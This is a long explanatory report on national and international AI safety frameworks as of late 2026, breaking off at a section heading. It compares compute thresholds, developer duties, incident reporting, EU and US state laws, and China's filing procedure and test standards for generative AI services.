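# Governance mechanisms in national and international AI safety frameworks

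## What are AI safety frameworks, and what can they require?

AI safety frameworks are the laws, codes, executive orders, guidelines and agreements that public authorities use to govern the most capable AI models. They focus on severe harms, such as help with building chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that escape their developers' control. Some also cover mass manipulation and violations of rights. Most of the frameworks date from 2023 or later. By December 2026, the European Union, China, South Korea, Japan and three American states had enacted rules that affect such models, while the United Kingdom and the US federal government relied mostly on tests that developers agree to. Some frameworks only require developers to publish a document, and a few let an authority keep a model off the market.

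"Safety framework" can also mean a company document in which a developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its own models. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies with such a document by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. Companies write these frameworks themselves, but California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require the largest developers to publish one and penalise them for breaking it.

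### Models, developers and deployers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 supplied much of the legal vocabulary. Its central term is "general-purpose AI model", which means a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of what is later built on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains why a regulator might single out the model as well as its uses. Training determines what a model can do, and every application built on the model inherits those abilities, so inspecting one application may not reveal them. The paper gives the example of sexual imagery of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce such imagery, and if it can, the imagery can appear in any application that uses the model.

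A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Statutes need a more precise definition, and most use a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This is measured in total floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the American states' is 10^26. Compute is a proxy for danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities are discovered only through testing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, uses no fixed number. It defines frontier AI by capability and includes agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and robots, along with the models inside them.

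The developer, which EU law calls the provider, trains the model and offers it to others. The deployer uses the model or a system built on it. For example, a company that trains a language model and sells access to it is a developer, and a hospital that builds an appointment assistant on that model is a deployer. The American statutes use the verb "deploy" differently. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party. Below, "deployment" means release in this sense, but "deployer" still means the party that uses the model.

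### Binding law and soft law

Binding law has legal force, so a regulator or court can act against a company that ignores it. Soft law consists of guidance, codes and commitments without that force. The distinction is less clear in practice because the two kinds of rule depend on each other.

Knowing that an instrument is "binding" is of little use without also knowing whom it binds and what it requires them to do. Developers may decline to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Meta has, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Companies that don't sign must show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explains in its comparison of the EU and US state laws. The state laws have a similar effect, but there the company writes its own promises and the statute then requires it to keep them. Executive Order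 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, requires federal agencies to design a scheme for examining new models but leaves developers free to stay out of it. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute but has no penalties.

### The mechanisms, from coverage to sanctions

A model meets the main mechanisms in roughly this order:

1. A coverage threshold determines whether a rule applies to a model or company at all, usually by training compute, revenue or both.
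2. A licence is permission that a developer must obtain from an authority before it trains or releases a model. Registration only puts the developer or model on an official list, and works as a licence only if the authority can refuse.
3. An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The developer, a government body or an independent third party may run it.
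4. A deployment threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer may not release a model, or may release it only with added safeguards.
5. Incident reporting obliges a developer to tell an authority about a serious incident, one whose harm is grave enough to trigger the duty. A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but did not.
6. Prohibitions rule out certain practices, capabilities or uses altogether.
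7. Enforcement is what follows a breach: a fine, an order to correct the fault, or in some places removal of the model from the market.

Few instruments contain all seven. The Illinois act, for example, has only a partial chain. It places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model above the compute line and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, naming its owners and contacts, and must pay a share of the administrative costs. It must write a safety framework that describes the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities. By the time it releases a model, it must publish a report with summaries of its risk assessments. An independent auditor checks every year whether it followed the procedures. The company must report a critical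 safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone's life is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act does not set a level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back.

The same statute contains both binary and graded rules. A binary rule has two outcomes. For example, a model either exceeds the compute threshold or does not, and a single operation can decide which. A graded rule changes in steps. The reporting deadline shortens as the danger grows, and the maximum penalty rises for repeat violations, while the amount charged within that maximum depends on the violation's severity. Legislators make this choice separately for each of the seven mechanisms and seldom choose the same kind of rule for all of them.

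### From Bletchley to Mythos

Governments began to focus on frontier models in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes strong support for regulation at the time, with OpenAI openly calling for licences for powerful models and the EU rushing to revise its draft AI Act to cover generative AI. In October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the federal government. State bills later based their compute thresholds on the order's. Days after the signing, the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the United Kingdom and the United States both set up AI safety institutes to test models.

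In May 2024, at the follow-up summit in Seoul, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to publish safety frameworks defining which risks the companies would treat as intolerable. CSIS counts twenty signatories. The EU's AI Act became law that summer.

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it would have required safety procedures before training, annual third-party audits, incident reports within 72 hours and the ability to shut a covered model down completely, with penalties that scaled with the cost of computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy opposition from industry and commissioned an expert report instead. That report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency. On September 29, 2025, Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53*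 (2025), a much lighter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener.

New York and Illinois followed with laws modelled on California's, which also revived parts of the vetoed bill. Both states adopted its 72-hour deadline, and Illinois adopted its annual audit. Neither adopted its shutdown duty. CSIS concluded, on evidence up to June 2026, that this "kill switch" had lost traction. That was fair at the time but may be out of date, because Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on kill switches and mandatory independent verification.

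Meanwhile, the US federal government was moving away from AI regulation. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that summer but dropped it, and in December an executive order created a task force to challenge such laws in court. International terminology changed too. The February 2025 summit in Paris was called the "AI Action Summit" and India's 2026 summit the "AI Impact Summit", and the British and American AI safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names.

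In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a restricted group. According to CSIS, Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems without human help. For the first time under Trump, the White House considered some form of government review before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of models being "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The June order was milder and voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, successor to the American safety institute, also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as it already did with Anthropic and OpenAI.

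In the same week as the order, members of both parties released a discussion draft of a federal framework that would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6 without waiting for a federal framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that he did so despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state regulation of AI developers.

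### The main instruments in December 2026

| Instrument | Year | Legal force | Enforcing body | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Binding | European Commission, through its AI Office, for general-purpose models | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 2025 | Soft law, one way to show compliance with the Act | None of its own; the AI Office supervises under the Act | In use since August 2025 |
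| California SB 53 | 2025 | Binding | Attorney General; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025, amended 2026 | Binding | Attorney General and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Binding | Attorney General and the state emergency management agency | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
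| US Executive Order 14409 | 2026 | Binding on federal agencies, voluntary for developers | None over developers | Signed June 2, 2026 |
| China's Interim Measures for generative AI services | 2023 | Binding | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | In force since August 15, 2023 |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | 2025 | Soft law | None | Published September 2025 |
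| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Passed 2024, promulgated 2025 | Binding | Ministry of Science and ICT | In force since January 22, 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | 2025 | Statute without penalties | None; a cabinet-level headquarters coordinates policy | Fully in force since September 1, 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | A government body without statutory powers over developers | None; it tests models by agreement | Operating, under its present name since February 2025 |

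Summaries of these laws often disagree about dates, usually because a law has several. The worst example is New York's RAISE Act. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026. The original text would have taken effect ninety days after becoming law, in March 2026. The amendment, in the version published by the New York State Senate, changes the effective date to January 1, 2027, and the state's consolidated statutes list the same date. Descriptions of RAISE from before the amendment are also unreliable on content, because the amendment repealed and replaced the entire article.

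The Illinois act takes effect a year before its most distinctive duty. Disclosure statements and incident reports start in 2027, but the duty to publish a company safety framework starts on January 1, 2028. The independent audit that checks the framework starts the same day, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer if that is later. In the EU, according to METR, developers had to comply a year before the AI Office could begin to enforce the rules. Of the three American state laws, only California's is in force, and the EU's power to penalise developers of general-purpose models is four months old. There is very little evidence yet on how any of these laws works under pressure.

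### Three comparative surveys

Three studies from 2026 compare these rules across jurisdictions. They count different things, so their figures can seldom be compared directly.

CSIS compared nine texts, with a cutoff in June 2026. Six are American state bills: California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315, Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630. The others are the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a Frontier Model Transparency Framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators. The sample suits a study meant to inform a federal law, but it is narrow. Neither the Michigan nor the Massachusetts bill had passed, and no Asian law is included. The texts are also not independent. SB 53 and SB 1047 have the same sponsor, New York and Illinois copied Californian language almost word for word, and Anthropic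 wrote its proposal to influence these legislative debates. Agreement among the nine is therefore weaker evidence of an international consensus than agreement among independent texts would be.

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that CSIS did not cover, including the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer. To decide which jurisdictions host one, they applied California's compute threshold to published estimates, and France (home of Mistral AI) and Canada (home of Cohere) narrowly qualified for inclusion. They read primary texts provision by provision in four areas: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and the detection of breaches, and serious incident reporting. Unlike ordinary policy trackers, they recorded the confirmed absence of a rule as data. They also asked outside experts to check the findings for individual jurisdictions. The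 study is still a working draft, with data up to July 30, 2026, and does not cover American or Chinese rules. Its percentages need some care because it counts provisions in national strategies and legislative proposals as well as enacted law. This partly explains its finding that only 22 percent of provisions are in binding law.

The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators in six dimensions, with a cutoff of August 31, 2026. The assessment measures governance readiness, defined as whether a country has publicly verifiable arrangements for areas such as evaluation, incident reporting and international cooperation. It excludes military uses and is not intended as a ranking. Contributors include university researchers from several countries and companies that build models, among them Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, but the reliance on public information is probably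 the larger limitation. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of new models. An assessment based on public documents could show that such a process exists, but hardly whether it works well.

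## Which models and developers do the rules cover?

The EU, three American states and South Korea all start with training compute when defining which models their rules cover, but they set different thresholds and attach different conditions. The same model can therefore face heavy obligations in the EU and none in California or South Korea. Most other jurisdictions set no numerical threshold and instead describe the covered AI in words.

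### The EU's two lines

The EU's lower compute threshold helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose AI. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to the law firm Freshfields, a model that meets this criterion is still excluded if it only transcribes speech or upscales images, and a model trained with less compute can still qualify if it can perform a wide enough range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) raised the threshold from the 10^22 FLOP proposed in a draft. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

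A developer whose model crosses the lower threshold must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

The AI Act itself sets the upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above it is as capable as the most advanced models, and classifies it as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source developers are not exempt. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notice, the developer can argue that the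 model is less capable than its compute suggests. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end only if the Commission agrees.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. In effect, the burden of proof is on the developer to show that a model above the threshold is not among the most capable, and on the Commission to show that a model below it is.

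A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25, which by itself would exceed the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Very little fine-tuning comes near this. A company that crosses the one-third mark usually has to document only its own changes. But the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that if the original carries systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

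Age matters too. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 into line.

### Compute and revenue in the American states

California's SB 53 has a compute test and a revenue test. A company that meets the compute test is a "frontier developer" with some duties, and one that also meets the revenue test is a "large frontier developer" with many more. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* sets out both tiers, and METR reads the law the same way. CSIS leaves out the lower tier when it describes the law as covering only models above 10^26 FLOP whose developers had annual revenue of at least $500 million.

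A frontier developer of any size must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, with details such as the release date, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. It must report critical safety incidents, and it may not retaliate against safety staff who report catastrophic risks. A large developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report, and send the state a summary every three months of the risks from its internal use of its models. The civil penalties that Gluck describes apply to large developers, so enforcement of a smaller company's duties is much weaker.

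Because affiliates' revenue counts, a laboratory with no sales of its own is large if its corporate group passes the mark.

New York's RAISE Act copies these definitions and both figures, and according to METR, so does Illinois. New York also limits its act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts accredited universities when they do academic research. An accredited university that used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model for academic research would therefore be a frontier developer in California but not in New York.

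The American laws can also apply earlier in a model's life than the EU's. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP, even if it has nothing to release. Apart from the early notice to the Commission, EU duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, which includes using it internally in processes essential to a service for others.

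### Korea's three conditions

South Korea also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but its rules cover a system only if it uses state-of-the-art technology and is capable of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. A system must meet all three conditions, according to Andrew Eichen, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, and the technology reporter 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*.

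According to a summary by the legal publisher Chambers, the draft decree combined a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP with criteria that the science minister would publish, taking into account the state of the technology and the degree of risk. A system would have to meet both the threshold and the criteria, so the minister could exclude some systems above the threshold but could not add any below it.

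It is unclear whether the rule covered any model when the government wrote it. Asia Business Daily reported during drafting that no model in the world met the standard, although the government expected some to do so. This appears to conflict with an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, that training xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A critical essay published by the IAPP lists the high threshold among several choices that narrowed the law's reach.

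Eichen lists several changes to a model that can make a downstream company responsible in Korea, including fine-tuning that alters a system's risk profile, changes to its architecture, and building the model into a high-impact system. Korea has no simple one-third rule like the EU's, so a modification that uses little compute could shift responsibility in Korea when it would not in the EU.

### Jurisdictions without a number

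Most governments have not set a numerical threshold for which models their rules cover. Schwab and colleagues found that seventeen of their twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or an equivalent. Fifteen of those rely on a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and Korea add a capability trigger, such as a compute threshold, and a power to designate.

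The definitions are often loose. Just over two thirds of the 52 in the study don't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is supposedly what makes a model general-purpose. Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan each define generative AI only by what it produces. Half of the definitions describe a model, and many of the rest don't make clear whether they mean a model, a system built on one, or a service. The distinction determines who has a duty, since rules about models apply to developers while rules about systems can apply to deployers.

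These vague definitions have limited consequences for now, because most of them are in guidance and strategies. A bigger problem is that fifteen of the twenty binding instruments in the study impose duties without defining general-purpose AI, so developers have to work out from each duty whether it applies to them.

According to 김, the Australian government has announced a law that would require frontier AI companies doing business there to undergo independent evaluation and report incidents, but it has not yet decided which companies the law would cover.

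### Three models against the thresholds

Engineers commonly use the formula C = 6ND to estimate the compute C, the number of operations needed to train a language model. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

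A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and training one with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^26. The first two examples are close to real models. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3 70B took just under 10^25 FLOP and Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25.

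| Rule | 70 billion parameters (6.3 × 10^24 FLOP) | 400 billion parameters (3.6 × 10^25 FLOP) | 1 trillion parameters (1.02 × 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, basic duties | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| EU, systemic-risk duties | Only if the Commission designates it | Covered, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Covered, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| California, and from January 2027 New York and Illinois | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, with the heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
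| South Korea | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if it also meets the technology and impact conditions |

The largest model exceeds the American and Korean threshold of 10^26 FLOP by two percent. If its developer had stopped training at 16 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and neither the state laws nor Korea's safety duties would have applied. Fine-tuning could still have brought the model under the state laws, because the American definitions count compute used for later modifications. Another 5 × 10^24 FLOP would take the total to 1.01 × 10^26.

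Margins this small are also within the error of the formula, which ignores some of the operations in a real training run. According to the law firm Baker Botts, Korea's guidelines allow cumulative compute to be measured by theoretical estimate, statistical methods, or hardware logs. There is no reason to expect these methods to agree to within two percent.

### How many models cross each line?

In May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. By those counts, the EU's systemic-risk tier covers about six times as many models as the American laws.

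These compute figures are uncertain, so outsiders can't say with confidence even which models from 2025 the state laws cover. Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025 and already has 33 entries, eight of them with no numerical estimate. Epoch believes that 22 more models fall below that level but cannot rule them out. It estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is above the threshold, but Epoch labels it speculative.

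CSIS's count of three is almost certainly too low by now. It omits Anthropic's Mythos, presumably because nobody has published a reliable estimate of its training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 (with a range of about 10 to 80), and more than 200 by the start of 2030. At least 324 models already exceeded the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP in May 2025.

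RAISE requires New York to publish a list of the large frontier developers that file disclosure statements, and 김 reports that the state has begun registering these developers.

### Does compute measure danger?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, and then use evaluations to help decide what safeguards those models need. Crossing a threshold such as 10^26 operations is a reason to examine a model, but doesn't by itself show that the model is dangerous. Compute is known in advance and correlates with capability, and outsiders can check the figure against hardware records.

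Epoch AI has run something close to a test of how well training compute correlates with benchmark scores. Many developers don't disclose their compute, so Epoch fitted curves to models with known compute and scores, then used the curves to estimate compute for the rest. To check the method, it held out some models with known compute and estimated their compute from their scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5. The check included only a handful of models, but the size of the error suggests that compute can distinguish a 10^24 FLOP model from a 10^26 FLOP one quite reliably.

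Training compute predicts a model's ability much less accurately close to a threshold. The Llama 3 model that used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP scored as if it had used 2.0 × 10^25, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24, scored as if it had used 1.5 × 10^25. Both are below the EU's upper threshold, but their benchmark results are more typical of models above it. These benchmarks measure general ability, and compute is probably less closely linked to specific abilities such as helping with a biological weapon.

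Developers keep finding better algorithms that get the same performance from less compute, so under a fixed compute threshold, the most capable model that escapes coverage gets more capable every year. These efficiency gains are why Epoch AI left the least efficient older models out of its curves for estimating compute from scores. It also declined to use the curves for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because a newer model would have needed less compute than they implied.

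Reasoning models raise a different difficulty because the thresholds count the operations used to train or modify a model, but not those used to run it. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use extra computation when they answer a question, so Epoch AI could not infer their training compute from their scores. Two models with the same training compute can have the same legal status even if one solves much harder problems when given more time to work.

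The objection that has most worried legislators concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability for a fraction of the compute. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he raised the broader concern that smaller and specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

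### Why New York dropped its clause on distilled models

An earlier version of RAISE addressed this gap. It covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million, as well as models above 10^26 FLOP that cost at least $100 million in compute. CSIS thinks legislators were responding to R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and which reportedly cost only $6 million.

The final text has no such clause. In CSIS's view, New York's legislators probably realised that naming one technique would leave out small, powerful models made with other techniques. Such a clause would also have been awkward to draft. CSIS calls R1 a distilled model, but Epoch AI describes it as DeepSeek's own V3 model with further training, and a company could have argued about which description was right.

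However, CSIS is inferring the motive. The 2026 amendment may lack a distillation clause partly or entirely because it took most of its text from California's law, which had none.

Michigan's pending H.B. 4668 instead uses spending thresholds. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had also spent more than $100 million on computing for models over the previous twelve months. This approach avoids defining distillation and accounts for the many experiments that can precede a cheap final run. But it would also cover many harmless models from large companies, and CSIS suggests that Michigan could drop the $5 million threshold and adopt a power of designation.

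### Designation, revenue tests and updates

Designation is the only measure now in force that can bring a dangerous small model under the strictest rules. A draft of California's SB 53 included a weaker version. The attorney general would have reported to the legislature on risks from smaller developers, but covering them would have required new legislation. The final law left the provision out. CSIS describes this procedure as slower and more democratic than the EU's.

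The EU can use its power only after someone notices the model, which means testing models that no rule has singled out for testing. The Commission must then show that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A specialised model of the kind Newsom described, dangerous in one field and mediocre elsewhere, might not meet that standard, and a narrow enough one would not be a general-purpose model.

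Revenue tests do nothing to solve this problem, because they reduce a company's duties if it has $50 million in revenue, even when it trains a dangerous model above 10^26 FLOP. They do reduce overcoverage. If Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models by 2030 is roughly right, a compute threshold alone would eventually cover start-ups and university groups whose models were nowhere near the frontier. A revenue test would spare them the heaviest obligations.

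The laws differ in who has to act to change the threshold. The European Commission must adjust the EU's threshold when technology requires it. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but the legislature has to pass them. According to Gluck, RAISE gives New York's regulators their own rulemaking authority. Korea's threshold is set by decree, so the government can revise it without a new statute.

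It is less clear whether the compute threshold should be raised or lowered, because a single threshold can't account for both growing budgets and better algorithms. As training budgets grow, regulators will face hundreds of covered models unless the threshold is raised. But as algorithms improve, developers need less compute each year to build an equally dangerous model, which is a reason to lower it.

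A threshold that rose as the most advanced models improved would keep the number of covered models small. In the median year so far, three notable models have used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, and Epoch AI expects only about 11 such models in 2030 if recent trends continue. Korea's state-of-the-art condition and the EU's comparison with "the most advanced models" already work somewhat like this. But a model doesn't become safer when a better one comes out. A system that could help someone build a weapon in 2026 could probably still do so in 2029, when it would no longer count as state of the art.

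## Where does a developer need permission to release a model?

No major jurisdiction requires developers to get a licence specifically to train or release a frontier model. China comes closest, because a company must complete a government filing before it opens a chatbot or similar service to the public. The EU requires checks before sale for certain uses of AI but not for general-purpose models, and New York requires the largest developers to register. People often call all of these "licensing", although the authorities have very different powers to refuse approval.

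### Licence, approval, registration and notification

A developer licence permits a company to carry on an activity, as a banking licence does. The authority assesses the company's competence, security and procedures, and can refuse the licence or revoke it later, but it does not have to examine every model. Model approval applies to one model at a time. The authority studies the evidence on that model and can keep it off the market while the company continues to sell its other models.

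Under a registration rule, the authority can send back an incomplete form but can't refuse to register a company because its model is dangerous. The authority only receives information under a notification rule. When a developer tells the European Commission that its model has passed 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the Commission cannot refuse the notice, and the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

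A procedure's name does not reliably show whether a developer needs permission. China's "filing" can keep a service off the market, while New York does not examine models, although it forbids large developers to operate without a disclosure statement.

### China's filing procedure

China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China (Article 2, English text in AGORA). They exclude companies and research institutes that build or use a model without offering it to the public. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the draft would have required every provider to apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, for a security assessment before launch. The final Article 17 limits this duty to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization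 capabilities".

A 2018 regulation had already applied that phrase to forums, chat groups, short video and other services that let people express opinions or organise. The same test appears in the rules for recommendation algorithms from March 2022 and for AI-generated media from January 2023, according to the law-firm overview *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026). A chatbot open to the public would normally meet this test.

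The procedure has four main steps:

1. The provider assesses its own training data, model and safeguards. A national standard describes the methods.
2. It sends the file to the local office of the CAC. The file must contain a safety assessment report, a requirement set out in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, the 2024 text on which the standard builds. In practice it also contains the user agreement, the rules for data annotators, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
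3. The local office reviews the file and can try out the service. The national CAC then makes the decision.
4. The CAC adds the service to a public list with a filing number, which the provider must display.

Article 17 does not mention approval, list grounds for refusal or set a deadline. English versions differ on who does the assessment. The Library of Congress describes providers applying to the CAC for one, while in the translation on CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, providers "conduct" it themselves. CYRILLA's wording is closer to the Chinese verb in the final text, and it fits a standard on how providers should test their own services. But officials who are dissatisfied with the results can send the file back for changes. The provider can't lawfully open the service to the public until the filing is complete, so in effect each service needs approval.

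An application that merely calls a model already on the list faces an easier process. Its operator registers with the local regulator instead of going through the national filing. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered applications by the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that the CAC then announced 48 services and 46 applications for January and February 2026. Digital Policy Alert also records another 72 services and 49 applications for March and April. That brings the totals to 868 services and 530 applications by the end of April 2026, if none has dropped off the lists.

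China added 446 services to its lists in 2025, about 37 a month, so a government can evidently process many applications. This is some evidence against the complaint that requiring permission would halt releases. But the lists include only successful applications, so they don't show how long companies waited, how many withdrew, or how much they changed their models to get approved.

### What a service must score

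The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the filing process, so a provider has a strong reason to meet it. An English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives these minimum test sizes and pass marks:

| Test | Question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
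|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 checked by people, and at least 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops a provider from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The 90 percent mark applies to the model's output before any filtering. Providers must also sample each source of training data and reject any source with more than 5 percent illegal or "unhealthy" content.

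The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism and obscenity. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The other two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The question bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the provider can distribute the rest as it likes.

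Because the pass mark is an average, a model can fail completely on one subject and still pass. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum 50 on terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that gave a prohibited answer to all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points. An average is a bad way to test for instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people, because a single accurate answer may be enough. It may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, which each do limited damage.

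The 31 risks don't explicitly include chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. A provider could put questions about explosives under terrorism or national security, and the list includes a general category for content that other laws prohibit. But the standard doesn't require anyone to measure whether a model gives a novice real help with a weapon or can break into a network. It requires regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 discusses catastrophic risks, but it is soft law.

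The World Internet Conference recommends more than the filing requires. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, its report recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance.

It is also unclear how strictly the CAC applies the standard. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts that the more stringent measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition and rapid turnover of models in China. The standard requires the provider to have a system for repeating the assessment in-house after an important update, so the version the public uses may differ considerably from the one officials reviewed.

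### The EU checks some uses before sale

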